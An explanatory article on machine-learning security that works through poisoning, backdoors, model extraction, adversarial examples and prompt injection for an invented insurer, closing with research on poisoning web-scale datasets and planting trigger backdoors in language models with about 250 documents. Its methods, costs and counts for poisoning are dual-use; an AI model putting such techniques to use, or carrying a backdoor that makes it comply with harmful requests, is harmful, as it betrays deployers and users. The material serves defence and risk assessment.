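# Security rules for machine-learning data, access and predictions

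## The three rules and the attacks behind them

Machine-learning security is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn their behaviour from data, and of defences against them. These systems have the weaknesses of any other software and some of their own. An attacker may tamper with the examples a system learns from, copy the system by collecting its answers, or feed it inputs designed to make it fail. In 2018 Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, condensed the attacks then known into three rules. Mądry and Kolter presented them as the "commandments" of secure machine learning in *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial at the research conference NeurIPS. Almost nobody who deploys a model could follow all three strictly, so people who build, buy or audit such systems have to work out how far to relax each rule and what they would risk by doing so.

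### Training, prediction and the API

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function's outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. In *Machine Learning*, an MIT lecture from the same year, Mądry writes the family of candidate functions as f(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, and the values that best fit the examples as θ*. A family that is too simple misses the pattern in the examples, while one that is too flexible also fits their accidental features. After training comes inference, when the owner gives the model new inputs and it returns predictions. Training data also includes any data the owner adds later to fine-tune or retrain the model.

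An imaginary insurer uses a model to score incoming claims for fraud. It trains the model on past claims, each with a form, photographs, a written account and a handler's verdict of genuine or fraudulent. When a new claim arrives, the model returns a score, and the insurer pays low-scoring claims at once. Garages and brokers file claims from their own software through an API, an interface that lets others send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without having a copy of it. Google and Microsoft were already selling predictions this way in 2018, and Mądry used their image and language services as examples.

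Developers normally judge a model by its error rate on test examples from the same source as the training data. Mądry and Kolter objected that inputs in real use come from somewhere else. Ordinary changes, such as new car models or a new claims form, are enough to cause errors, and an attacker who deliberately chooses the inputs is the extreme case.

### Five attacks

In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In an example from Mądry's lecture, five copies of one photograph, each labelled "George Clooney", go into the dataset, and the trained model then outputs "George Clooney". Engineers had long known that bad data make a model worse in general. To Mądry and Kolter, this seemed less of a problem for deep learning, which uses large many-layered neural networks, than for older methods, possibly because such networks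 memorise. They worried more about poisoning aimed at particular predictions, and cited a 2017 result by Koh and Liang, who manipulated many predictions with a single poisoned input. At the insurer, a garage that deliberately gets padded invoices past the handlers for a year poisons the next version of the model, because those invoices enter the archive as genuine.

A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of an attacker who poisons an image classifier so that any picture containing a square of white pixels gets the label the attacker wants. Other pictures get their usual labels, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Mądry and Kolter called such backdoors "undetectable",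 which may have been too strong even then. Papernot thought that defenders often have the advantage, because they can work on the model after the attacker has committed to a trigger (*A Marauder’s Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, keynote, October 2018).

*Model extraction* means reconstructing a model's parameters or behaviour from its responses to queries. A competitor might send many made-up claims to the insurer's API, record the scores, and train its own model on those claims and scores. Tramèr and colleagues had shown in 2016 that access to a prediction API alone was enough to copy a model. Mądry concluded that the thief can make money from the copy and that a private dataset stops being a competitive advantage.

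An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The tutorial's example is a photograph of a pig, which a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a carefully computed pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, makes the same classifier label it "airliner" with 99% confidence. Such attacks also work on physical objects. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, Bo Li of the University of Illinois showed a video of a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck to it. The detection software mistook it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign and recognised it correctly only when the car was very close.

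A *black-box attack* uses only queries and the model's answers, without access to its parameters. For example, a fraudster might file the same claim repeatedly, changing a phrase or a photograph each time and keeping every change that lowers the fraud score. The resulting claim may well be an adversarial example; "black-box" refers to the method used to find it.

### The rules as they stand on the slide

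The slide gives each rule with a reason in brackets:

1. "Thou shall not train on data you don't fully trust", because of data poisoning.
2. "Thou shall not let anyone use your model (or observe its outputs)", with the one exception "unless you completely trust them", because of model stealing (the slide's name for extraction) and black-box attacks.
3. "Thou shall not fully trust the predictions of your model", because of adversarial examples.

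Mądry, in *Robustness and Interpretability*, another talk of 2018, used the same words.

Following the data rule literally would end most deep learning. Deep learning is "data hungry", in the tutorial's words, and its users "can't afford to be too picky" about sources. Mądry says more bluntly in the MIT lecture, "We train on data we cannot fully trust". The insurer could, in principle, keep only past claims that its own investigators had verified, but that would leave a small and probably unrepresentative part of the archive, since investigators mostly look at claims that already seem suspicious.

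The access rule conflicts with the reason for having a model. In his lecture, Mądry drew the life of a model as training, then inference, then a stage labeled "Profit??". An owner who sells a model as a service profits only by answering customers' queries, and the owner can completely trust few of those customers.

Keeping a model's parameters secret and letting outsiders see only its answers does not guarantee security. Mądry and Kolter asked their audience, "Does limited access give security?", and answered, "In short: No". They pointed to the extraction work of Tramèr and colleagues, and to six papers from 2017 and 2018 on building adversarial examples from queries. Mądry noted in his lecture that the number of queries such attacks need "can be very high", even if newer methods had reduced it. Limiting access can therefore still make an attack slower and more conspicuous, which is worthwhile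 for many systems.

The prediction rule is less strict than the other two because it forbids only *full* trust. The insurer complies if a claims handler looks over the model's verdicts. But if a handler checks every claim, the model saves no labour, so the insurer must relax this rule somewhat too to get the savings it bought the model for.

The speakers answered the question "Are we doomed?" by saying that people need to rethink how they do machine learning and treat attacks as stress tests, and neither meant the slide as a reason to despair. The rules are a summary and don't measure how often any of the attacks happens or how much it harms the victim. Evidence that the attacks are real has grown since then. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks have been demonstrated under real-world conditions and are becoming steadily more sophisticated, and that the widely used defences have limits.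 They decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept because, they say, this depends too much on the application.

### Two other starting points

Papernot, then at Google Brain, approached the same attacks from classical computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper of 1975, had described design principles for protecting stored information from unauthorised use or modification. Papernot went through ten of them and asked what each would require of a learning system. (The risk analysis by BIML (2020), a machine-learning security institute, gives its whole second part to the same principles.)

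The most useful rule for a deployer is probably *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system denies any access that nobody has expressly allowed. Papernot's example is a medical insurer's model that sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. An applicant whose records show only near-sightedness belongs in none of these groups, yet the model has to pick one. A system with a fail-safe default would withhold low-confidence predictions. Papernot also described a version for training, in which the owner trains a candidate model on each new batch of data and compares it with the current model on held-out examples. If performance shifts too much, the owner discards both the candidate and the batch.

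Attackers can get around both mechanisms, and Papernot claimed only that they make attacks harder. An attacker can alter an input to raise the model's confidence as well as change its answer, and someone poisoning the training data can shift the model gradually. A backdoor would pass the batch test if it didn't change the model's answers on ordinary examples.

Another of the ten principles, *least common mechanism*, says to minimise the mechanisms that all users share. Papernot applies it by treating data sources and users differently. An owner can run computationally intensive poisoning checks on data from the internet and skip them for data that a trusted party collected and labelled. A robust model that needs more computation can answer strangers, while a lighter or more accurate one answers trusted users. Mądry's rules distinguish only between trusted and untrusted, but Papernot's scheme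 allows degrees of trust, which a deployer needs to relax a rule without dropping it.

Two more principles apply to the access rule. *Complete mediation* means checking that every access is authorized, which is hard for a public service with little information about who its users are. *Compromise recording* means keeping reliable records of break-ins the owner could not prevent. Papernot considered this largely unsolved for machine learning because it was unclear how to distinguish the queries of someone preparing an attack from those of a legitimate customer.

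The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, wrote its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) for people who run systems. It advises them to assess the risk and consequences of a compromise, then apply defences in proportion. A revised edition, *Machine learning principles*, followed on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK* (2024), a regulatory news notice. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the revised edition among its references. The revised principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, operation and end of life. The NCSC says they are not a checklist, and they exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

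On data, the NCSC softens Mądry's prohibition, allowing untrusted data "only as a last resort", because researchers have tested the techniques for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings. It also warns that whenever data collected after launch change a model's behaviour, possibly untrusted people are shaping it, so the owner should treat the retrained model as a new one. On predictions, it asks designers to imagine that the model's error rate suddenly spikes and to work out how they would notice, since they cannot rely on the model itself to reveal the problem. Fixed if-then rules outside the model can limit the damage. For example, the insurer might refuse to pay any claim above a certain sum without a handler's approval, whatever the score. The 2022 edition notes that such restrictions may also limit the model's benefit. The revised edition discusses *prompt injection* alongside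 adversarial examples. Prompt injection is text, in material a language model reads, that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. A claimant's written account could contain such text if the insurer used a language model to read it.

The two approaches differ on secrecy. One NCSC principle is "Minimise an adversary's knowledge". The NCSC reasons that attacks often begin with reconnaissance, and that if an owner announces which open model it fine-tuned, attackers can develop attacks on that model that may also work on the fine-tuned version. Papernot, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *open design*, thought the gains from a secret design "quite limited". An insider can leak the model, someone can recover it from a device that runs it, and a patient outsider can extract a substitute and test attacks on it.

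Papernot's position is stronger for testing, because a defence that works only while the attacker is ignorant will fail at the first leak. The NCSC's advice still makes sense as a publication policy. The NCSC acknowledges that some attacks need nothing beyond the model's output, and says only that these are technically harder. An owner can test as if the attacker knows everything and still see no reason to publish the details.

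### What a deployer has to decide

Under the data rule, the insurer must choose which past claims to train on and whose labels to accept. It must also decide what record of origin to require from each source. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency and other partners, describes general practices for keeping such records. Finally, the insurer must decide whether the next round of training can include claims that arrive after launch, and who can stop a bad batch or restore an earlier model.

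The access rule covers who gets an account and how much each account holder sees. A garage may need to see only "paid" or "referred", while an engineer diagnosing a fault needs the score. The insurer also has to limit queries and decide which patterns of use look like copying or probing, though honest brokers will sometimes show the same patterns in a busy month. It then has to say what happens to an account that shows them.

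For the prediction rule, the insurer first needs to know how well the model performs when someone is trying to fool it, which ordinary test accuracy does not measure. It then has to decide which predictions can trigger a payment without a person's approval, up to what amount, and how it would recover a mistaken payment.

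## Deciding how strictly each rule must hold

How far the insurer can relax a rule depends on who could take advantage, what they would gain and what the attempt would cost them. Security engineers write this down as a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can touch. A deployer can build one and use it in five steps:

1. List everyone who can write to the training data, directly or through records that later become training data.
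2. List everyone who can send the model an input or see an output.
3. List everything that acts on an output, whether a person or another program.
4. For each possible attacker, state the aim, the knowledge, the access and the cost of an attack.
5. Estimate the yearly loss from relaxing each rule and compare it with what the relaxation saves.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) classifies attackers' aims using the usual division of computer security. An attack on availability makes the model useless, an attack on integrity makes it wrong on chosen inputs while it otherwise works, and an attack on confidentiality reveals the model or its training data. BIML's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides any learning system into nine parts: raw data,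 dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. A deployer can check that the lists are complete by asking who can reach each part.

### The claims example

The insurer runs two models. A classifier scores photographs of damaged cars. A language model, which the insurer bought from a supplier and fine-tuned, reads the claim letters. The insurer retrains both every month on the claims it has closed. Its 400 partner garages query the models whenever they file a claim. Each year the insurer automatically pays 40,000 claims under $2,000, up to $80 million in total, without anyone reviewing them individually. All figures about the insurer are invented.

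| Possible attacker | Access | Likely aim | Knowledge | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Writes the letter, takes the photographs, learns whether the insurer paid | One inflated payment | Almost none | An evening's work and the risk of prosecution |
| Partner garage | Files many claims and sees every result | Repeated inflated payments | Which claims have passed before | Low per claim, but discovery ends the partnership |
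| Rival firm using a garage's account | Queries and answers | A copy of the models | The general type of model | Thousands of made-up claims |
| Claims handler | Gives verdicts that become training labels | A share of a fraud | The rules for referral | Low, with dismissal if caught |
| Data engineer | Datasets and parameters | Theft or sabotage | Nearly everything | Low, though logs may show it |
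| Intruder at the model's supplier | The language model before the insurer bought it | A backdoor in many customers' systems | The base model, not the claims | High |

The payment system, the handlers' queue of referred claims and next month's training run all use the models' outputs. Deployers easily overlook the training run. When the insurer pays a claim automatically, the claim closes as genuine without a human verdict, so if the models miss a fraud in March, April's training run trains them to treat similar claims as honest. McGraw and colleagues list this kind of feedback loop, in which a model's outputs return as its inputs, among the risks of raw data.

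### Putting a figure on the loss

For attacks that come one claim at a time, the yearly estimate is a product of three numbers:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose people try 500 times a year to get a doctored claim past the models, 20% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1,500. The expected loss is 500 × 20% × $1,500 = $150,000 a year. If the attackers adapt to the models and succeed 80% of the time, the expected loss rises to $600,000. Across the 40,000 automatic payments, that is $3.75 a claim in the first case and $15 in the second. The insurer can compare these figures with the cost of having a handler read each claim.

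The insurer should also question the figure of 500 attempts. An attempt brings in $300 on average at a 20% success rate and $1,200 at 80%. Grosse and colleagues assume, as most security economists would, that people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost. A trick that works better will therefore attract more users, so an estimate that raises only the success rate understates the losses from adaptation. At 80%, 1,000 attempts would cost the insurer $1.2 million.

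Poisoning and theft need separate estimates because one success can affect many claims. For instance, a backdoor in the photograph classifier would let through every claim that carries the trigger until somebody noticed.

### The argument for changing the design instead

One answer to these losses is a *robust* model, trained to resist adversarial examples. In the 2025 conference paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not build one yet. By their figures, training a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Changes to the system around the model are often cheaper, and their effect is easier to predict.

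They support this with a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of inputs that are attacks. The robust model's accuracy is lower by z. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error under attack costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. The expected cost per prediction is then:

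- ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p
- robust model: (1 − A + z)(c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

If both kinds of error do equal harm, the two lines are equal when z = A × p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the cost of the extra training.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. A borrower who got a loan by mistake may give the money back, while a fraudster has already moved it abroad. This difference matters for the insurer. Suppose its accuracy is 95%, an ordinary error costs $300 and a successful fraud costs $1,500 (all invented figures). With 500 attempts against 40,000 automatic payments, p is about 1.25%, and the insurer could accept a loss of 5.7 points of accuracy.

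The assumption that every attack succeeds matters just as much, and the insurer can replace it with its own success rate s. The acceptable loss of accuracy becomes:

z = c_a p (s − (1 − A)) / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

If 20% of attacks succeed, the insurer should give up no more than 0.9 points for a robust model, but if 80% succeed, it could give up 4.5. Both limits are too high in practice, because some attacks would also succeed against the robust model. So whether the insurer should build one can depend on whether attackers adapt, even if nothing else in the calculation changes.

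Raff and colleagues would rather lower p. They recommend requiring people to register before they can query, adding hand-written rules that an attacker would also have to satisfy, and auditing a random sample of predictions with careful labels, which also gives a statistical upper bound on how common attacks are. Retraining helps too, since an attack built against the old model may fail against the new one. They propose digitally signing each training example together with its label to guard against poisoning, so that any later alteration can be detected.

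They tried these ideas on eight published cases. In one, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In-person registration and a cryptographic key for each user would have removed most of that risk, regardless of how well the face recognition worked. Robust training looked most useful where either an earlier break-in had exposed the model or the product ships to users who can take it apart, as antivirus software does.

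### Whether the argument survives attackers who adapt

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Defences inside the model have a poor record against such attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and circumvented seven. This counts against hasty robust training at least as much as against Raff and colleagues, since a company could pay for robust training and gain very little robustness.

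Design measures also differ in how well they hold up once attackers know about them. An attacker who knows about the $2,000 limit will file claims for $1,990, but the limit still caps the loss. A hand-written rule that refers claims with blurred photographs stops working once the garages hear of it and buy a better camera. In the estimate, the insurer can count the full benefit of a limit on losses, but if a measure relies on recognising an attack, the insurer should test it against someone who knows how it works.

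Raff and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that an adversary with enough time and resources will succeed, and that as a company improves its other security, attacking the model becomes the easiest way in. They recommend at least putting robustness on the long-term plan. For some organisations, including banks and financial institutions, they say it should be a primary concern because the possible reward keeps attackers coming. An insurer that pays claims automatically is much more like a bank than like the average company their general advice is meant for.

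Their judgement on poisoning fits the insurer's situation least well. They rate it "unrealistic" for an attacker without full knowledge of the system, partly because anyone who must alter large amounts of data could use the effort better elsewhere. Raff and colleagues had already reached this view in a 2023 preprint, and they describe the ratings as their own inference and judgement. The insurer's garages don't have to break in to alter training data, because they supply it every month as part of their normal business. A signature would correctly show that a padded invoice arrived exactly as the garage sent it. Monthly retraining makes old attacks less effective, but it also gives a patient garage twelve chances a year to influence the models.

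### What attackers have been seen to do

Researchers often construct adversarial examples from the model's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Computing them exactly requires the model's parameters, so this is normally a *white-box* attack, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database for such attacks and found none. They then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been widely known for decades and still worked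 on a modern detector.

This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that refined ones are rare, because the samples were all pages the detector had been uncertain about. A page that fooled it completely would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a slide about whether real attackers compute gradients.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the query count doesn't reflect the hours people put in. The equivalent expert in the claims example is a garage owner who has filed invoices for twenty years.

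Later work on other detectors suggests the same. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without querying the model or knowing anything about it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who does search, but by trial and error rather than with gradients. Such searches may work less well than the literature suggests. Researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found the attacks less effective against real cloud APIs and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the experiments.

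Newer evidence on model theft undercuts Raff and colleagues' doubt that anyone would bother to copy a model when building one might be easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports frequent extraction attempts on Google's own models by companies and researchers around the world, all through legitimate API access. One campaign used over 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hackers or propaganda operations it tracks.

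Gemini is a much more valuable target than a claims model, and the group inferred the purpose of that campaign from the breadth of the questions. But the group also warns that a competitor might copy a custom model tuned for financial analysis, and Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) adds that other businesses with AI models will likely face such attempts soon. The insurer should therefore keep the rival firm in its table, though probably near the bottom.

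The language model adds the risk of prompt injection. Threat-intelligence staff at Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes in 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for hidden instructions to AI systems. They matched known phrases, had Gemini classify the hits and checked the results by hand. Most were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, and these were crude. Still, malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

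Google does not give the starting number for that growth, and the scan left out most social media and any unfamiliar wording. The team expects more and better attacks, partly because attackers are using AI agents to lower their costs. An attacker also has more reason to put an injection in a claim letter than on a web page, because the attacker knows that an insurer will read the letter and may pay out.

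None of these sources gives a success rate for doctored insurance claims. Based on them, it is reasonable to expect simple tricks from people who know the business, but the insurer will have to measure how often those tricks work itself.

### Errors that spoil the assessment

Papernot thought that keeping a model secret adds little security, though many owners assume it makes the model safe. In another of Raff and colleagues' cases, a spam filter unintentionally left traces of its scoring in the emails it handled. Researchers used these traces to build a copy of the filter, and worked out on the copy how to get past the original. Apruzzese and colleagues still see value in defences that work only against people with limited knowledge, because most real attackers are like that. The insurer can enter secrecy in the cost column of its table, but it shouldn't remove an attacker from the table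 because the model is secret.

Counting only outsiders is just as common, and survey figures can encourage it. Grosse and colleagues questioned 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data. But the researchers counted clients as well as employees as part of the company, so the insurer could truthfully have given that answer while 400 garages supplied its data. Only 4.8% of respondents worked in finance or insurance, and the researchers warn that real exposure may be larger than public access suggests.

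The same survey shows that outsiders can indirectly reach training data that its owners consider inaccessible. Of the respondents who called their training data inaccessible, only 47.1% said that none of it came from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from such sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tune models that somebody else trained, which is why the insurer's table has a row for its supplier.

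Owners also forget that the inputs a model receives now will later be used to train it. The best-known example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to write racist messages, and Raff and colleagues note that nobody had to approve what it learned before the changes went live. The insurer retrains monthly instead of continuously, which gives it time to check each batch of data, but the delay only helps if someone does the checking.

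The fraction of the data that an attacker controls also matters, but most of the poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues reviewed assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, which few of their survey respondents' companies would allow. At a 20% success rate, 100 frauds a year would enter the insurer's archive as genuine, equal to 0.25% of the 40,000 automatic payments. That is far below what most of those studies tested, but the frauds could all come from one garage and resemble one another.

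### Choosing what to relax

With the table filled in, the insurer can apply each rule more strictly to some people than to others. It has to relax the access rule for the garages, but hiding the scores from them makes weak spots harder to find. A garage that learns only whether the insurer paid has to submit a whole claim to test each guess.

For predictions, the insurer can keep paying small claims automatically if it could bear losing $600,000 a year, and preferably somewhat more, since successful fraud would attract imitators. It should base the decision on this pessimistic figure because the $150,000 estimate holds only until one garage finds a trick that works and tells the others, and the insurer may not hear about it for months. If $600,000 is too much, lowering the $2,000 limit reduces the loss from each successful fraud, even if the models get no better at spotting it.

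The data rule should stay strictest for claims that the insurer pays automatically. These are easy to collect and make up a large part of the archive, but only the models that the insurer is about to retrain have assessed them. Claims that a handler examined deserve more trust, but not complete trust, because the table also includes handlers.

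## Choosing data sources and estimating the poisoning risk

A deployer should judge how far to trust a data source by who can write to it, which may have little to do with who owns it. The insurer owns its archive of closed claims, for example, but the garages wrote much of what is in it.

### Ranking sources by who can write to them

The table runs roughly from sources with few, identifiable writers to sources with many or unknown ones. The insurer's examples are invented.

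| Source | Who can write to it | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Own measurements | Staff, and anyone who breaks in | Photographs by its own assessors |
| Contracted labels | The contractor's workers | Verdicts from an outside claims office |
| Licensed datasets | The seller and everyone the seller collects from | A database of repair prices |
| Lists of web addresses | Whoever controls each address on the day of download | Links to public photographs of cars |
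| Periodic snapshots | Anyone who can edit the site, until somebody reverses the edit | Encyclopedia articles about vehicles |
| Open crawls | Anyone who can publish a page or leave a comment | Posts from motoring forums |
| User feedback | Every user, as often as they use the system | Closed claims from 400 garages |
| Outputs of other models | Whoever trained or prompted the model | Synthetic claim letters |
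| Third-party pretrained models | The supplier and everyone behind its data | The language model |

User feedback could rank higher or lower for poisoning risk. The insurer has more control over garages than over strangers on a forum, because it has a contract with every garage and can end it. But a garage knows that its claims will reach these models within the month, whereas a stranger posting on a forum doesn't know whether the insurer will ever train on the post.

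Pretrained models come last because the buyer usually can't see what went into them. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most research on backdoors assumes an attacker who controls at most 5% of the training data. A malicious model builder could poison all of it, so a defence that works when 5% of the data is poisoned may not work against the builder.

Most suppliers are presumably honest, but they can still pass on data that someone else has poisoned. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, NCSC New Zealand and other agencies, recommends that buyers ask for formal certification that a model's training data contained no *known* compromised data. The certification is worth requesting, though a supplier that never checked its data could honestly sign it. The guidance also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources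 to check it. The insurer can follow this advice for the datasets it assembles itself, but its language model was almost certainly trained on crawled text before the insurer bought it.

### Two routes into web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an attacker could get poisoned data into a dataset. For years, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could do this and had studied the effects of the poisoned data.

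One poisoning attack replaces web content after someone has published a dataset that links to it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and might breach copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put up different pictures, which the dataset still pairs with the old captions. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

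Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied and logged the requests. They served no pictures, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The NSA guidance repeats the $60 figure, which is accurate but easy to misread. It is the price of controlling the pictures, but an attacker can't change the captions and so needs pictures whose captions already suit the attack. When Carlini and colleagues simulated a complete attack on a local copy of LAION-400M, they assumed a budget of $1,000 for domains. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made an image filter classify a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. Even at $1,000, such an attack is cheap. Several of the datasets now include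 hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed.

The other way is to time an edit just before a snapshot. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a copy of the English edition twice a month. The copying software works through the articles in order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the page was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

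Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. A well-timed edit can therefore enter the snapshot and stay there after editors have removed it from the live page. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

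The 6.5% figure is the chance that a single malicious edit to an average article reaches the snapshot. The guidance's wording, "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", suggests that an attacker could poison that share of the encyclopedia. Doing so would require editing every article, which Carlini and colleagues expected blocks and limits on editing to prevent. The figure also assumes the best timing, which they picked with hindsight. Even so, the odds are quite good for an attacker who wants a few hundred poisoned pages. Getting 250 pages into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, and fewer if the attacker tried again after each reversal or chose pages that nobody watches.

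### Poisonings outside the laboratory

Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016, is a confirmed case, and its users needed neither expired domains nor timed edits.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset, and they looked for one. They searched two image datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed since publication. Three domains in the smaller dataset looked suspicious, but a speculator had bought one and was showing advertisements on it, and the other two had never changed hands. In LAION-400M, they sampled a few thousand domains and found nothing that looked malicious.

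The search was narrow. By August 2022, about 4.2 million domains in LAION-400M had at least one altered picture, so a few thousand is a small sample, and this method would not find a poisoned encyclopedia article or forum post. Alterations this common are also weak evidence of poisoning, since websites resize and replace images all the time. A report of poisoning should count as alleged until someone has shown that the change was deliberate and that it affected a trained model.

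### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Until 2025, most studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the attacks they tried.

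The researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

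Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The team gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show that the attack had worked.

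The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. It worked even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The arithmetic for the largest model shows how far this is from the older assumption:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = about 0.00016% (the rounded percentage gives back 416,000 tokens)
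- 0.1% of 260 billion, a share used in earlier work = 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents

One person could write 250 documents in a few days, whereas 155,000 would need a campaign.

The team then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training partway through, with poisoned text that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples the model had seen largely determined whether the attack succeeded.

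The fine-tuning results matter more to most deployers, because few train a language model from scratch. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial service to switch to German. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, had a much larger effect than dataset size. In a dataset of 1,000, the number needed fell from 90 to 20 as the team raised the learning rate sixteenfold.

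For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the success rate, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The second exponent, 0.86^β, shrinks quickly as β grows, and once it is near zero, the size of n hardly matters. By this formula, an attacker facing 100 times as much data needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The team warns that slightly different data could produce a different equation, so the formula is better for showing the trend than for calculating a safe number.

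### What the study left open

After this first, long stage of training, called pretraining, developers put a language model through *post-training* before releasing it. These further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a small simulation, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

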